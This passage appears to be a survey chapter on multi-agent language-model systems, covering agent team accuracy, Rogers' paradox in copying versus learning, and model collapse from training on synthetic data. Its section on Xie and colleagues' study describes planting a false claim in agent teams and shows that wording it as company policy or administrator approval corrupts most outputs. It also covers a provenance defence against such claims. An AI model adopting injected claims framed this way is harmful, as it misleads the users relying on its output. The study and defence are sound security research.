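The agent's next verdict was "false" if *s*ᵢ was at least one half. A self-weight (*α*) of 0.75 usually gave the most accurate results. The formula adds up the neighbours' votes, so an agent's own share of the total weight shrinks as it has more neighbours. An agent with two equally confident neighbours gives itself 60% of the total weight, and one with six gives itself only a third (0.75/2.25).

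At that setting, the accuracy of GPT-4o groups rose from 79% with two neighbours per agent to 85% with six, and agents agreed after 3.4 rounds instead of 5.1. This fits Barkoczi and Galesic's result, since the formula is a kind of majority vote. However, densely connected groups made more high-confidence mistakes. Han and colleagues report only that standard errors were below nine percentage points, so the six-point gain could be partly chance. The models were also already old when the paper appeared.

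### Teams with and without a coordinator

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, all with the same computing budget, on six sets of tasks, including web research, financial analysis and software repair. It reported an "error amplification" of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for teams with a coordinator. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how often answers were wrong. The differences in completed tasks were much smaller.

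| Arrangement | Error amplification | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Independent agents | 17.2 | 37.0% |
| Agents that debate | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Coordinator and workers | 4.4 | 46.3% |
| Coordinator, with messages between workers | 5.1 | 45.2% |

Teams of agents working independently failed at 63% of tasks, about 1.2 times the 53% failure rate of single agents. Even this difference is weak evidence against having agents work independently, because the system joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote.

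The best arrangement depended on the task. A coordinator improved the score on financial analysis by 81%, because workers could research separate questions at the same time. In a planning task based on the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the last, all four kinds of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent.

### How one false claim spreads

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, followed a single false claim through teams built with six popular frameworks for running several agents together. An agent has adopted the claim if its output states it or depends on it. If *s*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability that agent *i* has adopted the claim by round *t*, then

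*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − *δ*)*s*ᵢ(*t*) + [1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)][1 − Π(1 − *βs*ⱼ(*t*))].

Here *β* is the chance that reading one adopter persuades an agent, *δ* is the chance that an adopter drops the claim, and the product runs over all the agents that agent *i* reads. With *β* = 0.37, the value fitted to teams in which all agents read each other, an agent has a 37% chance of adopting the claim after reading one adopter and 75% after reading three. The model therefore double-counts evidence, because three adopters are more persuasive than one even if they all got the claim from the same place. The fitted curves follow the data closely, though a close fit is easier with two adjustable numbers per network.

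While adopters are rare, the model predicts that the claim will spread if

*βρ* > *δ*,

where *ρ* is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records who reads whom. It is *n* − 1 if all *n* agents read each other, and √(*n* − 1) if a hub and its workers read each other. The fitted values of *δ* were between 0 and 0.025, which means that agents hardly ever dropped the claim and that almost any network with loops meets the condition. The condition can also miss a danger. In a strictly one-way chain *ρ* is zero, yet a false claim can still reach the last agent.

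In the first experiment, Xie and colleagues gave one agent a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source. In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually adopted it, including in teams with a reviewer. The claim moved down chains one agent at a time, reached all workers at once after a hub adopted it, and spread almost immediately where agents read everything. Adopting the notice may have been reasonable, because it looked like an ordinary project update.

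In two frameworks with a hub, the adoption rate was 100% when the claim started at the hub, but only 16% and 10% when it started with a worker. This gap is larger than in the averaging example, where the hub had twice a worker's influence.

Wording also made a large difference. A false claim sent as a plain message rarely affected the final output, but one that appeared to be company policy or to have an administrator's approval corrupted the output in 85% to 100% of runs in five frameworks. The sixth, CrewAI, had a rate of 32% to 52%, although it has the same hub-and-worker topology as LangGraph, which had a rate of 100%. Topology alone is therefore a poor guide to how vulnerable a team is. Vaid's experiments suggest the same, since improper shortcuts spread far less between neighbours when honest agents posted warnings.

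### Blocking claims before others rely on them

Xie and colleagues also built a defence based on provenance. It splits each message into single claims before delivery and compares them with a record of confirmed claims. It delivers claims that follow from the record and returns those that contradict it to the sender, along with the conflicting evidence. The fastest mode delivers all other claims with a warning that they are unverified. The balanced mode first checks those from hubs, and the strict mode checks them all.

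| Defence | Outputs free of the false claim | Tokens per usable, clean output |
|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 12,700 |
| Fastest mode | 89% | 21,200 |
| Balanced mode | 93% | 30,800 |
| Strict mode | 94% | 57,600 |

These are averages over three frameworks and three ways of presenting the claim. In the worst case, when a claim was presented as company policy in LangGraph, the fastest mode kept only 58% of outputs clean. The verifier also used a knowledge base the researchers had built, and many real projects have no such reference for new claims.

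Detecting false claims did little good unless the system also blocked them or sent them back. With detection alone, 3% of outputs stayed clean, compared with 2% with no defence.

*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader record that would also show why agents changed their beliefs, meaning the commitments that guide what they do next. The system would store each belief with its evidence and sources, and a "Cognitive Firewall" would limit or reject changes that had weak evidence and strong signs of manipulation.

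Li and colleagues give the example of an online auction in which a seller secretly controls a group of agents. The agents bid and post comments, and a buyer takes their apparent agreement as evidence that the item is valuable. A simple provenance record would list the agents as separate sources, so the system would also have to find out whether they were independent. Li and colleagues base their argument on examples like this and on earlier research on manipulation. Among the unsolved problems, they list false alarms and the difficulty of running such a system at scale. Xie and colleagues' test without blocking gives the firewall some support because it suggests that a record of claims protects agents only if the system can act on it.

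## The balance between copying and finding out

A provenance record can show which agent made an observation, but some agent has to make it first. Finding something out takes effort and copying the answer takes almost none, so each agent has a reason to leave the work to others. In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (1988), the anthropologist Alan Rogers showed how this leads to Rogers' paradox, in which copying spreads without making anyone better off.

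### How copying spreads without helping

Suppose a large group of agents needs the current price of a part, which changes between rounds with probability *u*. A correct price gives an agent a payoff of 1, and an outdated one gives 0. Some agents, the testers, look the price up at the source, which always gives them the correct price but subtracts *c* from their payoff. The other agents each copy a randomly chosen agent from the previous round, which subtracts nothing.

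A tester always earns 1 − *c*. A copier is right only if the price hasn't changed and the agent it copied was right. If *p* is the share of copiers and *a* is their accuracy, then in the long run

*a* = (1 − *u*)[(1 − *p*) + *pa*],

because the copied agent was either a tester, which was certainly right, or another copier, which was right with probability *a*. Solving for *a* gives

*a* = (1 − *u*)(1 − *p*)/[1 − *p*(1 − *u*)].

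When copiers are rare, nearly all of them copy a tester, so their accuracy is close to 1 − *u*. If *u* is smaller than *c*, they earn more than testers and copying spreads. As it spreads, more agents copy other copiers, so the information they get is older. If everyone copied, nobody would notice when the price changed, and accuracy would eventually fall to zero.

Copying stops spreading when *a* has fallen to 1 − *c*. Copiers then earn as much as testers, so no agent gains by switching. But every agent already earned 1 − *c* before any of them copied.

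The table shows an example in which the price changes 5% of the time and looking it up costs 0.3.

| Share of agents that copy | Copier's payoff | Tester's payoff | Average payoff | Share of agents that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 100% |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 95% |
| 62% | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 92% |
| 80% | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 83% |
| 88% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 74% |
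| 95% | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 51% |

The group does best when about 62% of agents copy. At that point, a tester can raise its payoff from 0.70 to 0.88 by copying instead, so the share of copiers keeps growing until it reaches 88%. Only 74% of agents then have the right price. The group's savings on looking up prices exactly offset its losses from using outdated ones.

### Which assumptions matter

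Rogers derived the result for an imaginary species, the snerdwump, in which natural selection favours whichever way of learning is more beneficial. AI agents don't reproduce, but the outcome is the same if their owners cut back on testing whenever copying looks cheaper.

If copying also subtracts from an agent's payoff, fewer agents copy, but the average payoff still ends at 1 − *c*. Choosing better sources to copy lets the group manage with fewer testers, but it doesn't raise the average either, as long as some agents only test and others only copy. The two kinds of agent can coexist only when their payoffs are equal, and a tester's payoff is fixed at 1 − *c*.

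The result depends on that fixed payoff and on each agent maximizing its own payoff. A developer who runs all the agents can make 38% of them test, which keeps the average at 0.81. The paradox is a greater danger when agents belong to different owners, or when each agent's reward depends only on its own results.

Rogers listed four things the model leaves out that might make culture beneficial:

- people may prefer to copy those who do well
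- they may prefer behaviours that work
- they may improve what they copy
- they may choose between copying and learning according to how good the available information is

The third occurred in the chains of video game players, who added what they had learned to the advice they received, whereas information in Rogers' model can only get older.

The model also assumes that each individual either always copies or always learns for itself. *Rogers paradox a solution* calls this obviously unrealistic, because most organisms that can learn individually can also learn from others.

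### Copying first, then checking

Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical social learning*, added individuals that do both. A critical learner copies first, checks whether the copy works, and finds out for itself only if it doesn't. If a check costs *v*, a critical learner earns

1 − *v* − (1 − *a*)*c*,

because it always ends up with the right answer but pays *c* only when the copy was wrong. If every agent is a critical learner, everyone was right in the previous round, so a copy fails only when the world has changed. With *u* = 0.05, *c* = 0.3 and a checking cost of 0.05, each agent earns 1 − 0.05 − 0.05 × 0.3, or 0.935, compared with 0.70 in Rogers' population.

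In Enquist and colleagues' model, learning can also fail and copying can introduce errors. They found that critical learners always do better than pure copiers and usually do better than pure individual learners. Once critical learning is common, it is stable unless copying is very unreliable, the environment changes very fast, or copying takes much more effort than learning alone.

If checking takes effort, however, pure copiers can benefit from other agents' checks. In the example, a pure copier in a group of critical learners would have a payoff of 0.95, slightly more than the critical learners' 0.935, so some agents would stop checking.

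Critical learning also requires that checking a copied answer take less work than finding the answer independently. A coding agent can often run a test in seconds to see whether a copied fix works, when finding the fix would have taken hours. But if an agent copies the price of a part, checking it means looking up the price, so copying first saves no work.

### Why heavy copying won a tournament

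*Why Copy Others?* (Rendell, Boyd and colleagues, 2010) compared many more strategies through a competition, which offered €10,000 for the best set of rules for when to copy and when to learn alone. Each of the 104 entries controlled simulated agents that chose among 100 behaviours with different payoffs, and any payoff could change. Researchers call this kind of problem a bandit, after the slot machine, and each option an arm.

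In every round, an agent made one of three moves:

- Innovate revealed the exact payoff of a new behaviour.
- Observe showed what one or more other agents were doing and what it paid, with some errors.
- Exploit performed a behaviour the agent already knew, and was the only move that earned anything.

Agents died at random, and those with higher average earnings were more likely to leave offspring that used the same strategy. A strategy's score was its average share of the population in the last quarter of each simulation. The entries first competed in pairs, then the ten best competed together.

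The most successful strategies learned almost entirely by observing, even though innovating took no longer and gave more accurate information. Observing worked better because agents tended to perform the best behaviour they knew, which filtered out bad ones for observers. For example, suppose payoffs follow the tournament's exponential distribution, with an average of 10. If each agent has tried three behaviours and performs the best, an observed behaviour has an average payoff of 18.3, compared with 10 for one learned by innovating.

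Copying a lot wasn't enough to do well, though. Strategies did worse if they spent too many rounds learning, or sometimes waited too long to start earning. The best ones learned mainly when payoffs dropped, a sign that the world had changed. The winner, discountmachine, also considered the age of each piece of information.

These results are compatible with Rogers' paradox. Rogers' copiers choose a source at random and keep using the copied behaviour whether or not it still works. The tournament's best copiers saw behaviours that others had already selected, took into account how old the information was, and responded when payoffs fell. They therefore tested a behaviour by using it, much as critical learners do.

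The tournament also measured how well a strategy spread against its rivals, not how much it benefited the population. A strategy that copies heavily can win because its rivals do the innovating, so its victory doesn't show that a population of only such copiers would do well. Copying also spreads against individual learning in Rogers' model.

People seem to copy less than these results suggest they should. *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* notes that several research groups have found that participants in laboratory experiments copied less than would have earned them the most. Theory predicts that people who can watch others explore will explore too little themselves, but *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* describes the evidence as mixed.

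### Language models that could watch their peers

In *From Solo to Social Learning* (2026), Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques adapted the tournament for language models. Ten agents played a bandit with 25 arms for 100 rounds. In each round, an agent could see which arm a peer had just pulled and the resulting reward before pulling an arm itself. Looking didn't use up the round, but thinking about whom to watch used tokens from the same limited budget as choosing an arm.

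The researchers first tested a hand-written rule for choosing arms. The rule adds a bonus to each arm's estimated payoff, with a larger bonus for arms the agent has tried less often, and picks the arm with the highest total. Some agents also used the rule to choose between watching a particular peer and relying on themselves. They earned about 0.26 more per round than agents that used it only to pick arms, mainly because they found good arms sooner. The advantage persisted when payoffs changed every 25 rounds and weakened when they changed every 10, as expected if copied information goes out of date.

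The three language models showed no such benefit. Being able to watch peers raised total reward by 1.5% for Qwen3-14B and 4.0% for Ministral-3-14B, but lowered it by 20.7% for GPT-OSS-20B. All three earned less per token, by 30% to 52%, though only the drop for GPT-OSS was statistically significant.

In 93% of the cases where a comparison was possible, the arm a GPT-OSS agent copied was better than the best one it had found for itself. But the group settled on a few good arms and stopped trying others. Qwen agents sometimes used up their tokens deciding whom to watch, and pulled an arm in only 81% of rounds, compared with 98% when they worked alone.

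Jha and colleagues tried to fix both problems. Reserving half of the budget for pulling an arm got Qwen agents to act in nearly every round. GPT-OSS agents explored more when the researchers blocked observation in a random 15% of turns and required them to pull an untried arm instead. With either change, agents that could watch peers still did not reliably outperform agents that worked alone under the same rules. More exploration is apparently not enough if agents don't weigh their own results against what they saw others do.

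### Copying and improving written skills

In the bandit, agents could only find good arms, not improve them. Jha and colleagues therefore ran a second set of experiments with skill files, which are written instructions that an agent reads before starting a task. For 49 rounds, groups of five agents practised following detailed instructions. In each round, an agent could revise or re-test one of its own files, copy a peer's, or leave its collection unchanged. The researchers then tested the files on new questions.

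They compared groups that had used the same number of tokens, including tokens spent finding the skills that others copied. This is close to Rogers' question of whether a population with copying does better than one without it. Groups that could copy were ahead by 0.14 percentage points with GPT-OSS-120B and by 0.98 with GLM-5.3-Flash, but neither difference was statistically significant.

Copying still helped GLM's groups improve sooner, although agents that worked alone caught up by the end. GPT-OSS groups used about a third fewer tokens for learning and reached similar accuracy. Part of this saving came from the design, because an agent had to test every new revision on 100 examples but could skip that test when it copied a file.

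The timing of copying also mattered. When the researchers gave each GLM agent four chances to copy, agents that spread them over the whole experiment finished 2.4 points above those that used them all in the first ten rounds, and 3.0 points above those that worked alone. Agents that copied later gave their peers more time to produce something worth copying. Of the files copied early in the experiment, 21% were still the starting file that every agent already had, compared with 4% when copying was spread out.

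However, copying left the groups with fewer separate ideas. At the end of a GPT-OSS run, the five agents' files descended from an average of one early revision, compared with almost five when agents worked alone. For GLM, the average was 2.3, compared with five. When all the files descended from one revision, a flaw in it could reach the whole group.

Simple rules for when to copy worked well here too. Groups that followed them used 76% to 78% fewer learning tokens than agents working alone in an automated search, and their accuracy was within about one point of those agents' accuracy. Choosing peers at random did about as well as choosing them by past results. The models were fairly small, so stronger ones may be better at deciding when to copy.

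### When agents choose to share

Agents can copy others' findings only if those findings are shared. In Jha and colleagues' experiments, findings were shared automatically, but in Eichhorn and colleagues' function-fitting experiment, agents had to decide whether to post. With eight queries per function and identical tasks, models that did better alone tended to post more. Among OpenAI's models, the average number of posts per run was zero for Luna, about 7 for Terra, 28 for Sol and 35 for Astra.

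Ability alone doesn't explain the difference. Working alone, Google's Argon 4 did only slightly better than Anthropic's Fable and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but its groups posted about 29 messages per run, compared with about 5 for theirs. Argon also gained three times as much from the board as Sol or Astra, though it posted no more than they did.

Argon may have stood out because its agents started to cooperate earlier. In one run that the researchers examined closely, Argon agents asked each other to hold back their queries until they had a joint plan, then tested different parts of each function. In a matching run, Astra agents first shared results after seven of their eight queries. By then, they could pool their findings but had little chance to avoid duplicating work. This explanation rests on a few runs, so it is only a plausible guess.

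Sharing helped Sol and Astra most when they had eight or sixteen queries per function. With 32, the gains largely disappeared, and some agents reasoned that they had enough data of their own. With four, agents often asked for general advice instead of specific measurements and rarely noticed that they shared tasks. Similarly, 46% of Sol agents read peers' messages when they had four queries, 80% when they had sixteen and 46% when they had 32.

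This experiment removed most of the conflict behind Rogers' paradox. Every agent had its own allowance of queries, and unused queries earned nothing, so an agent had little reason to let others do the testing. Five agents with eight queries each could make and share 40 observations of the same function. The functions never changed, so the data couldn't become outdated, and posting carried no penalty. Argon's gain shows how much agents can benefit from pooling evidence under these conditions, but not whether they would keep gathering it if each query reduced their own reward.

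### Asking a model instead of finding out

People who can ask an AI model face a similar choice. Models learn from what people write, so if people increasingly write what a model told them, later models will have less new evidence to learn from.

Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025), in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, added an AI system to a simulation of Rogers' model. In each round, the AI's accuracy was set to the population's average. People could learn for themselves, copy another person, or ask the AI. The long-run result was the same as when everyone learned alone, even when learning from the AI took less effort or was more reliable than learning from another person.

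The researchers then made the AI unavailable whenever people would do better by learning for themselves. People relied on it much less, but in the long run the population was no better off. This rule protects people from a bad AI, but more and more people still use a good one until its advantage is gone.

Letting people check the AI's answer and learn for themselves when it was wrong helped, but less when the world changed very quickly. The population also did much better if the AI could find things out for itself reliably and with little effort. An AI that did so with little effort but badly made matters worse, unless people checked its answers. This matters for current agents because those that run code or search for sources find some things out for themselves.

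Collins and colleagues also considered what happens if people lose skills by relying on AI. In one simulation, each use of the AI multiplied a person's chance of learning successfully alone by 0.9, so ten uses reduced it to about 35% of its original value. They assumed this rate rather than measuring it. The loss of skill made the population do worse, even though people checked the AI's answers. The population recovered if people could also learn from each other, which carried a larger penalty in the model but didn't reduce their skills.

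### An accuracy set by the cost of finding out

Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, gives exact formulas for a similar situation. Each fact changes with probability *u* between one model release and the next. Some people find facts out for themselves at cost *c*, and the rest ask the current model for free. The next model then learns from what both groups write. If *f* is the share of its training text that comes from people who found out for themselves, and the model passes on facts without loss, its accuracy is

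*a* = (1 − *u*)[*f* + (1 − *f*)*a*].

This is Rogers' equation, with asking the model in place of copying another agent. People switch to whichever option pays more, so accuracy settles where asking and finding out pay the same:

*a* = 1 − *c*.

With *c* = 0.3, the model ends up right 70% of the time. If better training or a larger size raised its accuracy above that, more people would stop finding things out, and its accuracy would fall back. Only a change in the cost of finding out would alter its long-run accuracy. At first, people benefit from the model because most of the text it learns from is still fresh, but their average payoff later returns to 0.70.

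To keep the model at 70% when *u* = 0.05, about 12% of its training text must come from people who found out for themselves. If models write 30% of the text directly, the share of people who must find things out rises from 12% to about 18%, and if models write 60%, it rises to 31%. Once models write more than 88% of the text, asking the model is no longer worthwhile.

Some people must keep finding things out even if the world never changes, because copying also loses information. If each fact has a 90% chance of surviving from one model to the next, 19% of the text must be fresh to keep accuracy at 70%. A model that always states the majority view in its training text needs more fresh data, because a new fact has to appear more often than the old one before the model changes its answer. In Le's simulation, such a model needed 32% fresh data instead of 12%.

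The claim that nobody gains depends on everyone having the same cost of finding out. Le also considered costs spread evenly between 0 and 0.6, with models writing 30% of the text. The model's accuracy then settled at 81%, and people's average payoff rose from 0.70 without the model to 0.84 with it. People with the highest costs gained the most. Accuracy still depended on cost, specifically the cost of 0.19 faced by someone indifferent between asking the model and finding out.

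### The price of checking

People can avoid the paradox by checking the model's answers if checks are cheap enough. Suppose the model is right with probability 1 − *c*, as in the previous case. A check exposes a wrong answer with probability *c*, and the person then gains 1 − *c* by finding out the right one. On average, a check is therefore worth *c*(1 − *c*), and it pays if its cost *v* is less than

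*c*(1 − *c*).

With *c* = 0.3, the limit is 0.21, so a check that costs 0.05 is easily worth it. As more people check, more of what they write is correct and the model improves. Each check then becomes less useful. The population settles where checking and simply asking pay the same, which happens when (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*) = *v*, or

*a* = 1 − *v*/(1 − *c*).

If checking lowers a person's payoff by 0.05, this gives 1 − 0.05/0.7, or about 0.93. People's average payoff is also 0.93, compared with 0.70 without checks. The result is stable because if some people stop checking, the model gets worse and the benefit of checking rises again.

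The table applies Le's formulas to several checking costs, with *u* = 0.05 and no text written directly by models.

| Cost of a check | Model's accuracy and people's average payoff | People who must keep working |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.93 | 68% check |
| 0.10 | 0.86 | 32% check |
| 0.15 | 0.79 | 19% check |
| 0.21 or more | 0.70 | 12% find out for themselves |

So most people have to check to reach 0.93, and this gets harder as models write more of the text. If models write 30% of it, 98% of people have to check. At 60%, the model's accuracy can't rise above 88% even if everyone checks, though people still get about 0.92 because they replace the wrong answers they find.

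These formulas assume that a check never misses a wrong answer. A check that misses half of them is worth half as much, so in this example its cost would have to be below 0.105. Asking a second model that makes the same mistakes may not be worthwhile even if it takes little effort. A link to the original source, or a test that the user can run, is more likely to provide the kind of check that the formulas assume.

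No study of real users has tested Le's account of how people choose. His experiments on small language models trained on each other's output tested how knowledge survives copying, not whether people ask, check or find out. Real developers also train on more than what their users write, and people may not notice when a model has become less reliable than their own research. So 1 − *c* is a prediction about a simplified world, not an estimate of any current model's accuracy.

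### When using AI makes people worse off

In Le's model, people end up where they started if they don't check. Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026) found in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* that people can end up worse off than before. In their model, people work in pairs and share the benefit equally. Each person can do their half of the work, have an AI do it with less effort, or do nothing. The AI's work gets worse as more people use it, because new models learn from the output of old ones.

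Suppose two people make a joint product worth 4.5 to each of them when both do their own work, and doing half of it takes effort worth 2. Each person's net benefit is then 4.5 − 2 = 2.5. With AI, doing half takes effort worth only 1.5, but the quality of AI work falls from 4.5 to 2.5 as the share of people using it rises from 0 to 100%. The population settles with half of people using AI, and the average net benefit is then 2.25, 10% less than before AI existed.

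Welfare falls because people who use AI bear only part of the loss from its lower quality. At this point, an AI user saves 0.5 in effort and reduces the value of the joint product by 1. The user bears half of that loss, which exactly offsets the effort saved. The partner bears the other half and gets nothing in return. Baumann and colleagues prove that welfare always falls if people would have done the work without AI, and if the quality of AI work declines enough that some of them still do it themselves.

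In Rogers' model, a tester's payoff is always 1 − *c*, and the average payoff returns to that level. Here, people who do their own work also earn less when their partners use AI, so the level that the average returns to drops.

The outcome is better for work that people wouldn't otherwise do. If the product is worth 3.5 and the costs stay the same, nobody works without AI, because they would spend 2 and get back only 1.75 of the value they added. AI then raises average earnings from zero to about 0.38, even with the same decline in quality. But a habit of using AI for such tasks can spread to work where it does harm. In a version of the model where people had to use the same approach for both kinds of task, spending more time on the tasks where AI helped could increase the overall loss.

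The size of these effects depends on how quickly AI work gets worse as more people use it, a rate that Baumann and colleagues assume rather than measure. They also assume that AI work is never better than human work, so their proof doesn't cover tasks where AI does better than the people it replaces.

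## Training on the output of other models

Baumann and colleagues had to assume how quickly AI gets worse as models learn from each other's output. Other researchers have studied this decline, known as model collapse, in lineages, sequences of models where each trains partly or wholly on the output of the one before.

### A curve that narrows

The simplest lineage uses normal distributions, or bell curves, instead of language models. Suppose a developer draws *n* numbers from a normal distribution and fits a new curve with the same mean and variance as the sample, which is the maximum-likelihood fit. The developer then draws *n* numbers from the fitted curve, fits another, and so on.

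A sample's variance around its own mean is on average slightly smaller than the variance of the curve it came from. If the original variance is *V*₀, the expected variance after *g* generations is

*V*₀(1 − 1/*n*)ᵍ.

With *n* = 100, each generation loses 1% of the variance on average, and about 37% remains after 100 generations (0.99¹⁰⁰). The factor 1 − 1/*n* also determines how quickly disagreement declines among agents that copy at random, because in both cases each generation is a limited sample of the one before.

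Most lineages narrow faster than this average suggests. After 100 generations, the median lineage keeps only about 13% of its variance, while a few that keep much more pull the average up to 37%. A standard correction, dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n*, keeps the expected variance constant. But the median lineage still keeps only about 36% after 100 generations, and the variance of any single lineage eventually shrinks to zero. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) therefore defines collapse by what is almost certain to happen in one lineage rather than by an average over many, which developers can't afford to train.

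The centre of the curve also drifts, because each fit places it slightly off and the next generation starts from there. With the corrected fit and *n* = 100, the centre typically ends up about one original standard deviation from where it started after 100 generations.

Rare content disappears first because a sample may not include it. If a fact appears in one document in a thousand, a sample of 1,000 documents has a 37% chance of not containing it. For a fact in one document in a hundred, the chance is 0.004%. Once a fact is missing from the sample, later generations of models can't recover it by copying.

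### The 2024 experiment

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues brought the problem to wide attention in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They distinguished early collapse, in which a model loses information about rare events, from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less. They also named two sources of error besides limited samples. A model may be unable to represent the data, as when a single bell curve has to fit two separate peaks, and the training procedure may favour some patterns over others.

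The main experiment in "AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" used Wikipedia text and OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million parameters. Each model generated continuations for short blocks of the original text, and the next model trained only on those continuations. The first model had a perplexity of 34 on real text, meaning it was roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely words. Later models had perplexities 20 to 28 points higher. In another version of the experiment, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and performance declined only slightly.

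By the ninth generation, the model answered a prompt about medieval church towers by listing jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. Later models mostly produced text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, but errors that built up over the generations also led them to produce some text that it would almost never have written.

The experiment probably exaggerated the narrowing. The researchers generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so removes variety even before the next model trains. In the harshest condition, later models also received no fresh data, unlike most commercial models.

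### Replacing data or adding to it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, pointed out that most earlier studies discarded the old data after each generation of models, whereas on the internet new synthetic text accumulates alongside older text. They found that keeping the old data can stop the error from growing generation after generation.

To see why, suppose that a model is just the average of all its data, and that each generation adds a batch of the same size. The new batch has an average of *m*ₙ₋₁ + *e*ₙ, where *m*ₙ₋₁ is the previous model and *e*ₙ is a random sampling error. The other *n* − 1 batches already average *m*ₙ₋₁, so the next model is

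*m*ₙ = [(*n* − 1)*m*ₙ₋₁ + *m*ₙ₋₁ + *e*ₙ]/*n* = *m*ₙ₋₁ + *e*ₙ/*n*.

When each new batch is added to the earlier ones, the error introduced in round *n* is divided by *n*, and its contribution to the expected squared error is divided by *n*². The total is therefore proportional to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. If each batch instead replaces the previous one, the total grows by the same amount every round.

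Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that the same pattern holds for linear regression. The table gives the expected squared error as a multiple of the first model's. The middle column is for a developer who discards the old data but generates more synthetic data each time, to match the size of the accumulated data set.

| Generation | Replace, same amount | Replace, growing amount | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
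| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

Using more synthetic data only slows the growth in error. Keeping the old data stops it, even though real data make up only 1% of the total by the hundredth generation.

The researchers also trained lineages of language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. Replacing the data made the models worse at predicting the original stories, while accumulating it left them as good as before or slightly better. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment tested whether a lineage stays close to its starting data, whatever that data's source. In a similar experiment with images of faces, error still rose slowly when data accumulated, and the models stopped producing minor details such as glasses.

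Dey and Donoho later found in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) that the bound applies well beyond linear regression. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard statistical assumptions, accumulating data can prevent collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero. But it also constructs artificial cases where those assumptions fail and a lineage collapses arbitrarily fast despite keeping all its data.

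When several models train on each other, the source of the data matters more than whether it is synthetic. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) shows that a model collapses if it gets data, directly or through other models, from models that receive nothing from a stable source, such as a fixed data set. A model trained entirely on the output of a stable model need not collapse, but it can still learn that model's errors. For example, a small model that learns about tax forms from a larger, stable one will not drift without limit, but if the larger model has the wrong filing deadline, the small one will probably learn it.

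### How harmful a small share is

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They showed that even if only 1% of the training data is synthetic, a model can reach a point where more data no longer improves it. In their analysis of linear regression, synthetic data adds an extra term to the usual error. When there is far more data than the model has inputs, this term is approximately

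*p*² × *M*,

where *p* is the synthetic share and *M* measures how far the pattern in the synthetic data differs from the real one. If *p* stays fixed, collecting more data doesn't reduce this term, so it sets a floor under the model's error.

The floor can be very low, however. With a synthetic share of 1%, it is one ten-thousandth of what it would be with only synthetic data, with 10% it is a hundredth, and with 50% a quarter. A developer whose model is still far above the floor would hardly notice it. The result also assumes *M* stays the same as the data set grows. If more data improves the models that write the synthetic text, *M* should shrink and the floor should fall.

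Dohmatob and colleagues define synthetic data as any training data that follows a different pattern from the test data, so human text with systematic mistakes would also count. Their theorem is best understood as a result about persistently wrong data, which includes poor synthetic data but not necessarily good synthetic data.

Research has found that larger models can suffer more from synthetic data, although the effect can reverse once a model is large enough relative to its data set. *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2026) uses a linear model to show how much more data developers could need as a result of training on synthetic data. In the linear model, reducing error to a tenth of its current level takes ten times as much data if all of it is real, but a hundred times as much if 10% is synthetic. These figures depend on the assumed quality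 of the synthetic data.

### Eight meanings of collapse

Part of the dispute is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, examined 28 papers and found eight definitions. Three concern average error and require either any increase, a catastrophic increase, or an increase without limit. Four concern changes in what a model produces, which are less variety, the loss or blurring of whole categories, the loss of rare content, and the appearance of content with no basis in the real data. The eighth is a change in how much a model improves with more data.

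Researchers who define collapse differently can disagree about the same result. In one study, the error of an image generator doubled within five generations and then levelled off. The study called this collapse because the error had increased, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued that it wasn't collapse, because the error had stopped increasing.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming predictions come from experiments that discard all real data, which developers don't do. They expect that average error will not rise catastrophically or grow without limit, but that future models will lose some rare content. The 2026 version of *Position*, which has a new title, makes the same case.

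If each generation of data is a sample of *D* items from the last, repeated sampling eventually leaves only one kind of item. The expected number of generations before this total collapse is proportional to *D* times the entropy of the original data, a measure of its variety. By one calculation, developers with about a quadrillion tokens of public text could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of collapse.

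Rare facts can still disappear even when total collapse is unlikely. If a fact appears once in a corpus and the next corpus is a random sample of the same size, drawn with replacement, the fact has a 37% chance of disappearing, whether the corpus has a million items or a quadrillion. After ten generations, about 84% of such facts will be gone, along with 18% of those that started with ten copies. A fact that started with a hundred copies will almost certainly survive all ten generations. A larger corpus therefore protects a fact only if it contains more copies of it.

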